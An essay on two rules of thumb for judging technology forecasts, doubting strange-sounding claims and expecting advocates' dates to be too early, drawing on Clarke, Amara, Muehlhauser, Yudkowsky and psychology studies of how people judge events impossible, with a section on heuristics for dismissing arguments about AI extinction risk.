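# Incredulity and Over-Early Dates: Two Rules of Thumb for Judging Technology Forecasts

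## Two rules of thumb for judging forecasts of technology

A speculative technology forecast is a claim that someone will develop a technology not yet demonstrated, usually by a stated date. Engineers, investors, government planners and popular writers make such forecasts, and the people who have to act on them can seldom check the engineering themselves. Many rely on two rules of thumb: a forecast that sounds too strange is probably false, and even when a technology is feasible, its advocates expect it too soon. Past forecasts give both rules some support, but both mislead people who apply them to the wrong part of a forecast.

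In October 1945 the British radio magazine Wireless World printed an article by Arthur C. Clarke, later famous as a science-fiction writer, who proposed relaying television around the globe from three crewed stations in space. He calculated that a station at a radius of 42,000 km would circle the earth once in 24 hours and so stay above one spot on the equator. It would need about 1.2 kilowatts of transmitter power to serve half the planet, while London's television service had needed about 3 kilowatts to cover a radius of less than fifty miles. No artificial satellite existed yet, and Clarke expected many readers to find the proposal "too farfetched to be taken very seriously". But in December 1958, as Clarke recalled in an American Heritage article, President Eisenhower made a broadcast by satellite, and relays in the stationary orbit followed in the 1960s.

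Nuclear power in the early 1970s seemed a much safer subject for forecasts than satellites. Reactors were already running, and American utilities ordered an average of 23 new generating units a year between 1965 and 1973. In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission forecast between 825 and 1,500 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000. The Energy Information Administration, the statistical arm of the Department of Energy, expected 1,200 gigawatts, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences; the country ended up with 98. The forecasters had expected capacity to grow by almost 700 gigawatts in the 1990s, but it fell slightly. A reader who judged forecasts only by how strange they sounded would have believed the ones about reactors and dismissed the ones about satellites.

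### What each rule is about

A technology forecast contains a feasibility claim, that the technology can be built, and a date claim, about when it will be. Someone who dismisses a forecast as too strange doubts the feasibility claim, while someone who moves the date later accepts that claim and doubts the date. Neither rule can therefore replace the other. For example, if fusion power is impossible, adding twenty years to the date doesn't correct the forecast, because the later date still assumes that fusion power will arrive.

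The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who forecasts machines far more intelligent than people, gave the incredulity rule its usual name. In 2005 he published a long reply to his critics, much of which Alan, in *Responses to contrarianism in AI*, reprints, and one heading in it is "The Criticism from Incredulity". The term covers rejecting a forecast because it seems too strange to happen, without naming a flaw in the case for it. Kurzweil's specimen was the chemist Richard Smalley, who called the idea of tiny robots working in the human bloodstream "silly". (One adjective, picked out by an opponent, is thin evidence of Smalley's reasons.)

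The philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticized the singularity, the idea that exponential technological growth leads to superintelligent machines and much else, in *Singular Simplicity* (2008). He objected that its "bold incredibility pushes aside incredulity", because the audience feels challenged to face the unthinkable and ordinary doubt starts to feel timid. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made a more useful point in *The Singularity Is Far*. He argued that the further ahead a forecast reaches, the less the lack of a counterargument counts in its favor, and he held quantum computers to the same standard. The roboticist Rodney Brooks in effect explained why in MIT Technology Review. When an imagined technology is far enough from anything that exists, nobody knows its limits, so a critic has nothing definite to refute. Incredulity is therefore not always lazy, since the case for a forecast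 is sometimes too vague to contain a flaw that anyone could name.

The rule about dates is familiar from the joke that fusion power is always thirty years away. The blog Unenumerated (2009) turned the joke into a test, under which a futurist deserves to be laughed at if he cannot explain why someone who predicted much the same thing thirty years ago was wrong. The question is a good one, but the laughter shifts from doubting the date to incredulity about the technology itself. A string of missed dates is a reason to expect the next date to be too early as well. It counts against feasibility only to the extent that the misses share an obstacle nobody has learned to overcome.

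### Four claims inside one forecast

Feasibility and date are only part of what most forecasters commit themselves to. A full forecast contains four claims:

1. Somebody can build the technology.
2. Somebody will have built it by a given date.
3. People will use it widely.
4. Its use will have certain effects, on warfare, say, or on where people live.

Each claim depends on the earlier ones, so a detailed forecast is less likely to come true than it sounds. Suppose a reader gives the first claim a probability of 0.8, and each of the three later claims a probability of 0.5 if the earlier ones come true. The whole forecast then has a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.1. Wide use and its effects also need separate dates, which forecasters often omit.

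The flying car is the standard joke about failed predictions, and the joke depends on treating these claims as one. The aircraft maker Convair flew a flying car in November 1947, but gave up soon after its first prototype ran out of fuel and crashed. Moulton Taylor, working in Longview, Washington, flew his Aerocar in 1949. One person could convert it for flight in five minutes. It drove at up to 60 miles an hour and cruised in the air at over 100. It cost $12,000, roughly $7,000 more than the cheapest light plane of 1951. Taylor built six or seven (the counts differ) but never reached large-scale production. He kept working until the late 1960s, when new legislation made his designs impractical.

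So a forecaster in 1940 who expected someone to fly a roadable aircraft within ten years would have been right about both feasibility and date, but one who expected families to commute in them by 1960 would have been wrong. Neither rule of thumb would have identified the reason for that error. Incredulity would have led a reader to doubt that the aircraft could fly, which it did, and postponing the date to 1980 would not have made the forecast correct. The reactor forecasts failed in the same way, because the reactors worked but utilities built far fewer than expected.

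Some forecasters have separated the claim that a technology will be feasible from the claim that it will be widely used. The Ladies' Home Journal (1900) published a list of prophecies for the year 2000, with a warning that they would seem "strange, almost impossible". One was that there would be air-ships, but that they would not compete with surface cars and ships for passengers. This was right about both the feasibility and the use of dirigibles, but for flight in general it was right about feasibility and badly wrong about use. The list also predicted that audiences would watch distant battles live on theatre screens and that pneumatic tubes would carry shopping to every home. The screens were the stranger idea in 1900, while the tubes needed no new science, only a great many customers willing to pay for them.

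### Underestimating time and underestimating progress

The word "underestimate" causes confusion in arguments about forecasts because people use it for two opposite mistakes. A forecaster who underestimates timelines expects the technology too soon, while one who underestimates progress expects it too late, or never. It is safer to call the forecast date too early if it passes before the technology arrives, and too late if the technology arrives before it. "Optimistic" is no clearer than "underestimate", because an early date is bad news to anyone who fears the technology.

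In 1945 Clarke, a well-informed enthusiast for spaceflight, dated two space technologies too early and one too late. In *Peacetime Uses for V2*, a letter to Wireless World, Clarke (1945) thought a small satellite full of instruments would probably come in five or ten years; Sputnik took twelve. He put stationary television relays "perhaps half a century ahead", and they took about twenty years. In the October article he doubted that atomic-powered rockets, which could reach the remoter planets, would take as long as twenty years, but rockets still leave the ground on chemical fuel. The rule that advocates expect things too soon therefore describes a tendency at most, and only a count of past forecast dates against outcomes can show how strong it is.

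### Clarke, Amara and Muehlhauser

Clarke (1962) later wrote the best-known attack on the incredulity rule, *Hazards of Prophecy*, which sorts wrongly negative predictions into two kinds. A failure of nerve occurs when a forecaster has all the relevant facts but cannot see that they lead to an inescapable conclusion. Clarke's example was the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who argued that practical flight was impossible when the means of achieving it already existed. A failure of imagination occurs when a forecaster reasons correctly from the known facts but does not allow for vital ones still undiscovered. For example, the philosopher Auguste Comte declared in 1835 that nobody could ever learn the chemical make-up of the stars. The spectroscope, which is used to identify chemicals in stars from their light, proved him wrong within about half a century of his death.

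Anyone who knows the physics can check a forecast for a failure of nerve by redoing the calculations with better assumptions, but no calculation will reveal a failure of imagination in advance, because nobody yet knows the missing fact.

Clarke's first law comes from the same work. It says that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he calls something possible, and "very probably wrong" when he calls it impossible. Clarke introduced it after discussing Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who did the most to reveal the structure of the atom and who made fun of people who hoped to harness its energy. Clarke thought such mistakes happen because too much knowledge can clog the imagination. He was partly joking (in physics, he defined "elderly" as over thirty). His examples are memorable failures, several of them by people who had mocked his colleagues in rocketry, and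 he did not count how often distinguished scientists were right to call something impossible.

The law also doesn't predict dates. Clarke believed that people would achieve anything theoretically possible if they wanted it badly enough, but he set no deadline. His own chapter includes an example of how long that can take. Charles Babbage had worked out the principles of automatic computing by 1819, and he spent £17,000 of public money and much of his own on a machine that the engineering of the day was not precise enough to build. A dozen years after his death, his biographer concluded that it would "doubtless" remain a theoretical possibility for ever. Electronic computers arrived in the 1940s. Babbage was right that automatic computing was feasible but was more than a century early, and his biographer mistook the delay for proof that it was impossible.

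The maxim people most often quote in support of the rule about dates comes from Roy Amara, who led the Institute for the Future, a Californian think tank. In the usual wording, we "tend to overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run" and underestimate it in the long run. Futility Closet's *Amara’s Law* (2026) dates the maxim to 1978 without a source. The science writer Matt Ridley, in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, found the occasion unclear and reports that colleagues place it in the 1960s or 1970s. In 1965 the computing pioneer J.C.R. Licklider printed a similar maxim, which he described as already in circulation, that people overestimate what they can do in one year and underestimate what they can do in five or ten.

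Licklider's wording has the advantage of being checkable. Amara's gives no durations, so people can always say that a disappointing technology is in its short run and a successful one is in its long run. Brooks, who admires Amara's law, also asks how long the long term is.

Amara's law is also about effects (the third and fourth claims), whereas the rule of thumb about dates concerns when a technology first exists. Brooks recounts that the first Global Positioning System (GPS) satellites went up in 1978, but the US military first used the system for its intended purpose in 1991, after nearly cancelling the programme several times. Civilian uses that the designers never imagined came later still. Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026), a column for the engineering magazine IEEE Micro, attributes such delays to friction from procurement, training, incompatible equipment and settled habits. MP3 compression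 solved the technical problem of sending music over networks, but the industry still lacked the licences and payment systems to sell it that way. Over the next two decades, many firms' separate experiments led to subscription streaming, which nobody had designed at the outset. Friction explains the delays in GPS and digital music well, but it gives no reason to expect forecasters to misjudge the date of a first working prototype.

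Luke Muehlhauser's short post *Futurism's Track Record* (2014) comes closest to assessing both rules together. Muehlhauser, who later worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote that educated opinion at any given time "almost always massively underestimates" what will become feasible. He thought futurists had judged feasibility far better, at least when they did not grossly violate known physics, but had often set their dates too early. In his view, neither group had shown much ability to predict which working inventions would sell or what their long-term social consequences would be.

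Muehlhauser offered this as an impression formed while tracking down old predictions and reading histories of invention. He said a systematic survey would be nice but expensive. Where a technology was still unproven, he looked at whether educated opinion had been moving towards the forecaster, so he counted the growing belief since 1955 in human-level artificial intelligence as a point in favour of those who had predicted it early. This works only if opinion tends to move towards the truth. A commenter on the post raised another worry, that without a fixed method of choosing old predictions, a historian ends up with the ones that were right or spectacularly wrong. Holden Karnofsky later reported in his newsletter Cold Takes that he and Muehlhauser had looked hard for systematic evidence and found little. The programmer Dan Luu tried to avoid hand-picking by starting from Wikipedia's list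 of well-known futurists, and came away with a much lower opinion of their record.

### Putting a number on a doubt

Expressing either rule as a number requires a few terms from probability. Suppose it rains in a dry town on one day in ten. For a resident who has not yet looked outside, 10 per cent is the prior, the probability she gives to a claim before weighing the specific evidence for it. She takes it from a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to supply a base rate. Her reference class is every day of the year, but she could have used only the days in April and might have got a different figure, and no theorem determines which class is right.

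Now she looks out and sees dark cloud. From experience she knows that 80 per cent of rainy days begin that way, and 20 per cent of dry ones. The likelihood ratio is how much more often a sign appears when a claim is true than when it is false, in this case 80/20, or 4. Bayes's rule, in its odds form, combines the two numbers:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a prior of 10 per cent means odds of 1 to 9. Cloudy mornings are four times as common on rainy days as on dry ones, so a cloudy morning raises the odds to 4 to 9, which is a probability of 4/13, or about 31 per cent. Counting days gives the same answer. Out of 100 days, 8 of the 10 rainy days and 18 of the 90 dry days begin with cloud, so rain follows 8 of the 26 cloudy mornings. Most cloudy mornings still turn out dry because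 rain there is rare.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 31 of every 100 mornings when she gives a 31 per cent chance of rain. A single morning's weather is almost no evidence of whether she is well calibrated. Technology forecasters rarely have a hundred outcomes to check. Many of their forecast dates are decades away, so they have few chances to find out that their 31 per cent should have been 10.

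The feeling that a forecast is absurd can go into the formula as a sign, like the cloud. Its likelihood ratio is the share of true forecasts that sounded absurd divided by the share of false forecasts that did. If half of the true ones and all of the false ones sounded absurd, the ratio is 0.5, and the reader should halve the odds. If the two shares are equal, the ratio is 1, and the feeling is not evidence either way. Clarke's mocked inventions help estimate only the first share. Estimating the second requires a count of mocked ideas that never worked, and hardly anyone has kept a list of those.

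## Find out why a forecast seems absurd

A reader can learn something about a single forecast by asking why it seems absurd, even without knowing how many mocked ideas failed. An engineer may find a forecast absurd because it violates the conservation of energy, while her neighbour finds it absurd because it reminds him of a film. Her reaction is much better evidence against the forecast than his.

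### The argument from incredulity

The argument from incredulity is "I cannot see how this could happen, so it will not." The conclusion follows only if we add the premise that if there were a way, I would see it. Anyone who accepts that premise has to accept the conclusion, so the debate should be about the premise.

A reader who replied to *What Evidence Ease of Imagination?*, a blog post by the economist Robin Hanson, called this kind of reasoning "argument by failed search". A failed search of a small drawer is excellent evidence that the keys are not in it, but a glance through the door of a warehouse is evidence of almost nothing. The difference can be put as a likelihood ratio. Let *s* be the probability that the judge would see a way if one existed. If no way exists, he is certain not to see one (leaving aside ways that he only imagines). If one does exist, he misses it with probability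 1 − *s*. So the likelihood ratio of his failure is

(1 − *s*) / 1 = 1 − *s*

Suppose two judges feel equally baffled by a forecast, and both start by giving the feasibility claim a probability of 50 per cent, or odds of 1 to 1. The judge whose *s* is 0.9 should multiply the odds by 0.1, which lowers the probability to about 9 per cent. The judge whose *s* is 0.1 should multiply them by 0.9, which lowers it only to about 47 per cent.

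The premise is reasonable when there are few possible ways to do the thing forecast, the judge knows the field, and he has looked for them. A structural engineer who can't see how a particular footbridge could carry a loaded lorry meets all three conditions, because steel can bear a load in only a few ways and she has calculated them. Comte met none of these conditions when he ruled out learning the chemistry of the stars, because the method depended on discoveries that had not yet been made. A long horizon also lowers *s*. A forecast for 2080 comes true if anyone finds a way before then, so the judge has to be confident that he can think now of whatever thousands of researchers might find in half a century. The same person might reasonably claim an *s* of 0.9 for next year's products and 0.1 for those of 2080.

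### The absurdity heuristic

Often, though, people call a forecast absurd immediately, without having searched for anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and the dangers of advanced AI, suggested in *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (2007) that this reaction is the mirror image of representativeness. Representativeness is a mental shortcut in which people judge something's probability by how closely it resembles a typical case.

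Yudkowsky's earlier survey of such errors, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006), describes the standard demonstration of representativeness. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman named Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student who had joined anti-nuclear demonstrations, and asked 88 undergraduates to rank statements about her by probability. They found that 89 per cent ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller". The longer description cannot be more probable, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but it looks more like Linda. The absurdity heuristic uses the same comparison to reject things. The less an event resembles what someone is used to, the less probable it seems, so an egg that unscrambles itself and a machine that thinks can seem equally improbable.

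Yudkowsky didn't consider the heuristic foolish in general, because most unsupported objects do fall, but he described three circumstances in which it misleads people. One is when they know the underlying law. A rising balloon looks wrong, but a cubic metre of helium weighs about a kilogram less than the air it displaces, and anyone who has done that calculation should ignore how the balloon looks. People find this hard until they see the balloon rise. In 1913 American prosecutors accused the radio inventor Lee de Forest of fraud, partly because he had told investors that the human voice would cross the Atlantic before many years had passed. Engineers first sent speech across it by radio in 1915.

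Statistical evidence can also conflict with a surface rule. Yudkowsky's example was studies that found no net benefit from additional spending on medicine, which sound absurd to anyone whose rule is that medicine cures. (Economists dispute the finding, but someone who rejects it only because of the rule hasn't joined the dispute.)

His last circumstance, that the heuristic fails when the surface features of the world change over the period in question, matters most for forecasts. Yudkowsky thought they usually do change over fifty years. He concluded that over the last few centuries, people who cried "Absurd!" had done worse than maximum entropy, meaning they would have done better to spread probability evenly over the possible outcomes. He did not think that anything can happen, though. As far as he knew, none of the 20th century's surprises had violated the conservation of energy, which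 physicists already knew in 1850. A reader replied that nuclear reactions do violate the 1850 version, and that physicists kept the law by counting mass as a form of energy. Even with that change, the law outlasted most of what people in 1850 thought normal.

### Has the future usually looked absurd?

One reader of *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* objected that the absurdities that came true are a highly self-selected sample, which applies to Clarke's examples too. He recalled a list of predictions from 1900, of which perhaps half had come true or nearly so. He thought distrust of the absurd was no great guide, but "a fair bit better than maximum entropy".

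Another reply contains the figures for a rough check. Suppose that calling a claim absurd means giving it 1 per cent, and that one such claim in ten comes true anyway. One way to score a forecaster is to multiply together the probabilities she gave to what actually happened, so that a higher product is better:

| Probability given to each of ten claims | Product when one comes true |
|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 0.01 × 0.99⁹ = 0.0091 |
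| 10 per cent | 0.10 × 0.90⁹ = 0.0387 |
| 50 per cent ("I don't know") | 0.50¹⁰ = 0.0010 |

As the reply argued, the forecaster who says "Absurd!" does about four times worse than one who says 10 per cent, because she loses more on her single miss than she gains on the other nine claims. But she does about nine times better than one who says he doesn't know. For Yudkowsky's comparison to hold on these terms, more than about 15 per cent of the claims that people put at 1 per cent would have to come true. He gave no count, and the actual figure could be above or below that. The safer conclusion is that a strange forecast may deserve a low probability, but its strangeness alone doesn't justify a very low one.

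We can't settle the question from memory either, because people who know an outcome overestimate how predictable it was. Yudkowsky describes an experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski, based on a real lawsuit, about a city that had decided not to hire a watchman for a drawbridge. One group was told only what the city had known, and 76 per cent of them thought a flood too unlikely to need precautions. A second group was told that the flood had happened, and 57 per cent of them found the city negligent for not foreseeing it. A third group was also warned about hindsight, and 56 per cent of them still found the city negligent. Someone who feels today that video calls were always a sensible prediction is judging with knowledge of the outcome, as the second group did.

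A further reply asked which aspects of reality keep their surface rules, and for how long. I think this is the most useful of the objections, and Yudkowsky's fifty-year rule doesn't address it. People still sleep at night, sit on chairs and live mostly in families, as they did in 1900, while the cost of sending a message to another continent has fallen almost to nothing. A forecast that some kind of computing will become a thousand times cheaper by 2060 may sound wilder than a forecast that people will give up chairs by then, but it conflicts with much less history, because people have used chairs for thousands of years and the cost of computing has never been stable. It therefore helps to compare the forecast's horizon with how long the feature it says will change has already lasted. This is also why incredulity is a better guide over two years than over fifty.

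### What experiments show about imagination

Hanson's post began with a political commentator who called a certain future "easy to imagine". The writer Will Wilkinson replied that it is just as easy to imagine the Kaiser winning the First World War. Hanson asked only whether people overestimate or underestimate the probability of scenarios that come easily to mind.

Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, had tested this before the 1976 American presidential election. Among 97 undergraduates, those asked to imagine Jimmy Carter winning then rated a Carter victory as more likely than those asked to imagine Gerald Ford winning. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined either a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the championship the year before. Those who imagined a good season more often predicted that the team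 would be invited to a major bowl game, but the two groups' predictions of its win-loss record did not differ. In both experiments, asking some students to explain the imagined event as well made no difference. Carroll took this to mean that expectations changed because the event had become easier to imagine, rather than because of any reasons the students had come up with.

How easily people can imagine something also affects how they use a probability they are given. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events*, a paper in *Psychological Science*, reports two experiments in which mock jurors read about a murder defendant who claimed that an incriminating DNA match was a coincidence. The jurors gave his claim more weight when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would match.

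Professional forecasters make a similar mistake. Yudkowsky recounts an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman ran at the Second International Congress on Forecasting. They asked one group of analysts for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and another group for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the same suspension would follow. The second group gave significantly higher figures, even though adding the invasion could only make the scenario less probable. Similarly, added details in a technology forecast, such as who will buy the technology and what the streets will look like afterwards, can make the forecast seem less absurd while lowering its probability.

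Past experience limits what people imagine. The geographer Robert Kates found that people on flood plains treated the worst flood they had recently lived through as the largest they needed to worry about. People may similarly treat the biggest technological change they remember as the upper limit on future change, though this is an extrapolation from research on floods.

### Mistaking the improbable for the impossible

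Developmental psychologists have studied incredulity more directly. In *Improbable or impossible?* (2007), Andrew Shtulman and Susan Carey asked 48 children aged 4 to 8, and 16 adults, whether extraordinary events could occur in real life. The children agreed with the adults that nobody can walk through a brick wall. But they also often said that events the adults considered merely improbable, such as someone drinking onion juice, could not happen. Preschoolers showed the same tendency when the researchers posed the questions differently in three more experiments.

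Many groups have since replicated the result, according to *Denying the possible*, a 2026 review by Goulding, Shtulman and colleagues. Children in China and Iran respond similarly, and children also say that unfamiliar machines, such as voice changers and motion detectors, are impossible. But when shown a bag with ten blue marbles and one red one, they generally accept that someone could draw the red one without looking. They seem to call an unlikely event impossible only when it is also odd in some other way.

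One explanation in the review is that children try to think of circumstances that would bring the event about, and call it impossible if they can't think of any. This closely resembles the argument from incredulity. On this account, adults instead ask whether anything would prevent the event. Another explanation is that children look for a similar event that they know has happened. Goulding and Friedman (2020), in *Children affirm the possibility of improbable events*, told 120 children aged 4 to 6 either ordinary or improbable facts, then asked whether a related improbable event was possible. Children were more likely to accept an event that resembled one they had just heard about. In a similar study, children who had heard of a person with a pet elephant were more willing to believe in a pet zebra.

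Children find a precedent more convincing than an explanation of the mechanism. When experimenters explained how a juicer works using apples as the example, children were no more willing to believe in cauliflower juice, but the same explanation with pickles made them more willing. In another study, six- and seven-year-olds could describe how somebody might get a peacock, such as from a pet store, and still deny that anybody could have one. Goulding and colleagues acknowledge that none of the proposed explanations fits all of these findings.

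Adults in these studies accepted onion juice about as readily as apple-eating, so the results don't show that people who reject technology forecasts are reasoning like four-year-olds. The experimenters also knew which events were possible, but nobody knows whether an undemonstrated technology is possible, and they asked whether things could happen rather than when. Carroll's students were predicting familiar contests at most a few months away, and only one of his two football measures changed. None of these results gives a number that a reader could apply to fusion power.

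The reliance on precedent probably carries over, because adults show it too. The more similar they rate an event to things that have already happened, the more likely they are to call it possible. Most people accept that someone could live to 120 but not to 200. Few of them know any biology that would rule out 200, but they know of people who have lived somewhat beyond 100. Precedent works well for judging human lifespans. But a technology that nobody has demonstrated has few close precedents by definition, whether or not it will work, so the lack of them does little to separate feasible proposals from hopeless ones. A feeling of absurdity that comes from this lack therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1, however strong the feeling is.

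Moral disapproval also affects these judgments. Adults who have to answer quickly become more likely to call immoral acts impossible, but no more likely to call merely improbable events impossible. Adults who consider more unusual actions permissible also tend to think that more extraordinary achievements, such as teleporting an object, may one day be possible. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that some people who call a technology impossible are partly expressing disapproval of it.

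### Deciding what to read and deciding what to believe

Nobody can examine every strange forecast, and in *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* the blogger Scott Alexander defended dismissing some of them on sight. He had made fun of Neom, a Saudi development whose plans included a building as tall as One World Trade Center and, by his comparison, as long as Ireland. A reader asked whether that was just absurdity bias. Alexander replied that every argument ends in a judgment of absurdity. If he calculated that the building would cost ten times its budget, he would be assuming that the Saudis can't build ten times more cheaply than everyone else. If he researched Saudi construction costs to support that assumption, he would still be assuming that they had no secret technology, and so on.

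He thought a writer addressing the public may stop arguing at the first point where the audience agrees. But he objected to writers who claim to settle a live dispute and then merely laugh. When he was young, he looked for rebuttals to a book on extrasensory perception and found only laughter.

Alexander had only what he called parts of a mediocre answer for someone thinking alone. A person can record their predictions, and if things they give a 1 per cent chance happen a third of the time, they are dismissing ideas too soon. They can occasionally check something they are already sure of. They can also ask why an idea reached them at all. Nobody needs to consider whether a random number between one and a million will be 282,058, because nothing singled that number out. Neom deserved some scrutiny because a government was prepared to spend $500 billion on it, so Alexander had to explain why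 a government would back a bad plan. He believed the explanation was that the kingdom's officials were afraid to disagree with its ruler, but he admitted that he hates arguments that explain away people's motives.

The machine-learning researcher David Krueger addressed the same problem from the other side, as someone who wanted colleagues to take the danger of AI catastrophe seriously. In 2019 Krueger, in *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails*, set out eight reasons why a busy researcher might never look at the argument ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, such as human extinction):

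- Only outsiders voice the concern, not experts.
- Alarm about new technology has a poor record.
- Nobody offers a concrete account of how the catastrophe would happen.
- It comes from science fiction.
- Nobody can test it.
- It is too extreme.
- It conflicts with the researcher's own experience of AI systems, which are stupid.
- It is too far off to plan for.

Krueger considered many such filters powerful and accurate, and he was undecided whether researchers who had seen only a few headlines were obliged to consider the argument. He also thought several of the reactions rested on factual mistakes, since a number of experts had voiced concern. Some readers objected that this made the reactions straw men. On the complaint about testing, one reader agreed that research without quick feedback is harder to do well, which had kept him out of the field for years, but he argued that trusting only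 what has already been tested would exclude every claim about the future, true or false.

The whole list is more useful for deciding which forecasts to read than for deciding which to believe. A reading filter is worth using if the time it saves matters more than the good forecasts it loses. Suppose an investor receives a hundred forecasts a year, each of which would take ten hours to examine, and five of them deserve it. If her filter passes ten, including four of those five, it works well, because it saves her 900 hours and loses only one good forecast. But she has learned very little about any one of the ninety she rejected, so if somebody asks her about one, she should give it a low probability and admit that she hasn't read it. High stakes are a reason to let more forecasts through, but they can't be the only reason, or anyone could claim her time by threatening a large enough disaster.

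The common reply to such lists is that the filters should lose most of their force once she has read the argument, because they were substitutes for inspecting it. A buyer who knows only a used car's mileage should rely on it heavily, but once a good mechanic has taken the engine apart, the buyer learns little more from the mileage. It is still useful if the mechanic may have missed a fault. Similarly, the filters still count for something with a long argument about AI, because even a careful reader can easily miss a bad step. Some people who know the case well still count several of Krueger's heuristics against it. But it would be a mistake to apply the full discount again, as though she had never read the argument.

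Resemblance to science fiction can be a sensible reason to doubt an idea, even if novelists are no worse than chance at choosing sound ones. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 ideas about future technology are sound, and that novelists pick 200 without regard to soundness, so that 20 of their 200 are sound. A member of the public hears about all 200. Of the other 800 ideas, he hears about 40 of the 80 sound ones, because researchers talk about them, and 36 of the 720 unsound ones. Of the ideas he has heard about, 10 per cent of those from fiction are sound (20 of 200), compared with 53 per cent of the rest (40 of 76). He therefore has reason to doubt an idea that resembles fiction, until he learns that researchers reached it from their own evidence.

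Filters also go wrong when everyone in a field assumes that someone else has examined the arguments. In *Facing AI extinction* (New Scientist, 2023), an AI researcher wrote that he had once assumed his colleagues had good reasons not to worry about extinction. After ten years in the field, he thought the main reasons were cultural and historical. Several waves of hype had come to nothing, so by 2012 most researchers had narrowed their ambitions to specific tasks and stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded. When outsiders raised the question, researchers dismissed them as ignorant and their worries as science fiction, often without knowing the arguments themselves. This is only one man's account, but in the situation he describes, experts' silence is weak evidence against a forecast.

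### Questions to ask about the reaction

A reader who finds a forecast absurd can work through six possible sources of the feeling. More than one may apply.

1. Does the forecast break a known law? Name the law and the step in the forecast that breaks it, then do the calculation or ask someone who can. If the conflict is real, the calculation is the objection and the feeling adds nothing to it. If nobody can find the step, drop this reason.

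2. Is there a base rate behind the feeling? Say which past cases it comes from and count them, including the ones that succeeded. Use the result as the prior, and don't then subtract more because the forecast also feels unlikely. (Karnofsky has tried to do this for forecasts that sound "too wild".)

3. Is it merely unfamiliar? Look for the nearest thing that already exists and list what would have to change. Check how long those features have been stable. If unfamiliarity is all that remains, and the horizon is long, leave the odds roughly where they were.

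4. Does it resemble fiction? Trace how the idea reached you. If the trail ends at a film, a low prior is fair. If it leads to people with measurements, judge the measurements. Be careful in the other direction too, because a vivid story can make a bad forecast easy to imagine and so too easy to believe.

5. Do you distrust the speaker? Ask what he gains if you believe him, and look for someone competent who gains nothing or would lose by it. If you find nobody, ignore his assurances and assess only the parts of the argument that you can check without him. An untrustworthy speaker gives you no reason to believe the forecast, but he is rarely so reliably wrong that his support counts against it.

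6. Do you dislike the conclusion? People hold unwelcome conclusions to a higher standard than welcome ones, as the psychologist Thomas Gilovich argued in a passage that Yudkowsky cites. Imagine an equally strange forecast that would please you, with the same evidence behind it, and write down the probability you would give it. If that figure is much higher, you have been applying two standards, and you should choose one before going any further.

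## Ask on what grounds it is called impossible

Experts who call a technology impossible usually have a reason, and a reader can often judge the reason without being able to judge the technology. The same expert may sound equally sure whether the reason is excellent or poor. It also helps to check the expert's original words, because the famous dismissals have changed a good deal in the retelling.

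### What Wright, Newcomb and Rutherford said

Collections of failed predictions often include Wilbur Wright's supposed remark to his brother Orville in 1901 that man would not fly for fifty years. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright* gives that wording without a source, while Muehlhauser's *Overconfident Pessimism* (2012) attributes it to a speech Wilbur gave in 1908. Time printed "a thousand years". Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* traces that version to Orville's later memory and quotes Wilbur's own account, in which he predicted that men would fly some day but not "within our lifetime".

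So Wright accepted that flight was possible but got the date badly wrong. The brothers made their first powered flight on 17 December 1903, according to the FAA's *A Legacy of Greatness*. He was pessimistic in 1901 because their new glider had far less lift than their formula predicted. Its longest glide was 389 feet. The brothers suspected an error in the published measurements they had used, but until they found it they couldn't know whether success was two years away or fifty.

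Simon Newcomb, Clarke's example of a failure of nerve, made a stronger claim in the same summer. In *Is the Airship Coming?* (McClure's Magazine, September 1901), he argued that a flying machine able to carry even one man from place to place would require "some new metal or some new force". His best-known sentence is in a later book, *Side-Lights on Astronomy*. He wrote that "no possible combination of known substances", machinery and forces could make a practical machine for flying long distances, and that the demonstration of this was as complete as a demonstration could be. Today in Science History and Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* print the sentence with slightly different wording but the same meaning. Newcomb says in the book's preface that he compiled the chapter from the McClure's article and another in the Independent.

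Newcomb's October 1903 article in The Independent also contains a concession that the collections leave out. He thought people in the twentieth century would quite likely discover natural forces that would let them fly between continents much faster than a bird. He had ruled out only flight by known means. He was still wrong, because the Wrights flew two months later with known materials and a petrol engine.

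Rutherford called atomic power "moonshine" at a meeting of the British Association in Leicester on 11 September 1933. Every version of the remark includes that word, but most of the other wording varies. The report in Nature, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), signed A. F., has "the merest moonshine". A wire story in the Otago Daily Times, *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), has him saying that experiments had proved such hopes to be moonshine. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) reprints the fullest version, from The Times. In it, Rutherford allowed that a proton fired at an atom might release much more energy than it carried, but said that "on the average we could not expect to obtain energy in this way".

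Rutherford was right about the experiment he was discussing, in which most of the protons hit nothing useful. Europhysics News (2011) likewise notes that his remark is true of a single reaction but that a chain reaction changes the situation. In a chain reaction, each atom that splits releases neutrons that split more atoms, so nobody has to keep supplying the projectiles. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the first evidence of fission in 1938, physicists in Chicago achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction in 1942, and a reactor first generated electricity in 1951. Muehlhauser puts Rutherford's remark 18 years before the first reactor went online, which is correct for the first reactor to generate electricity, but the Chicago reactor ran nine years after the remark.

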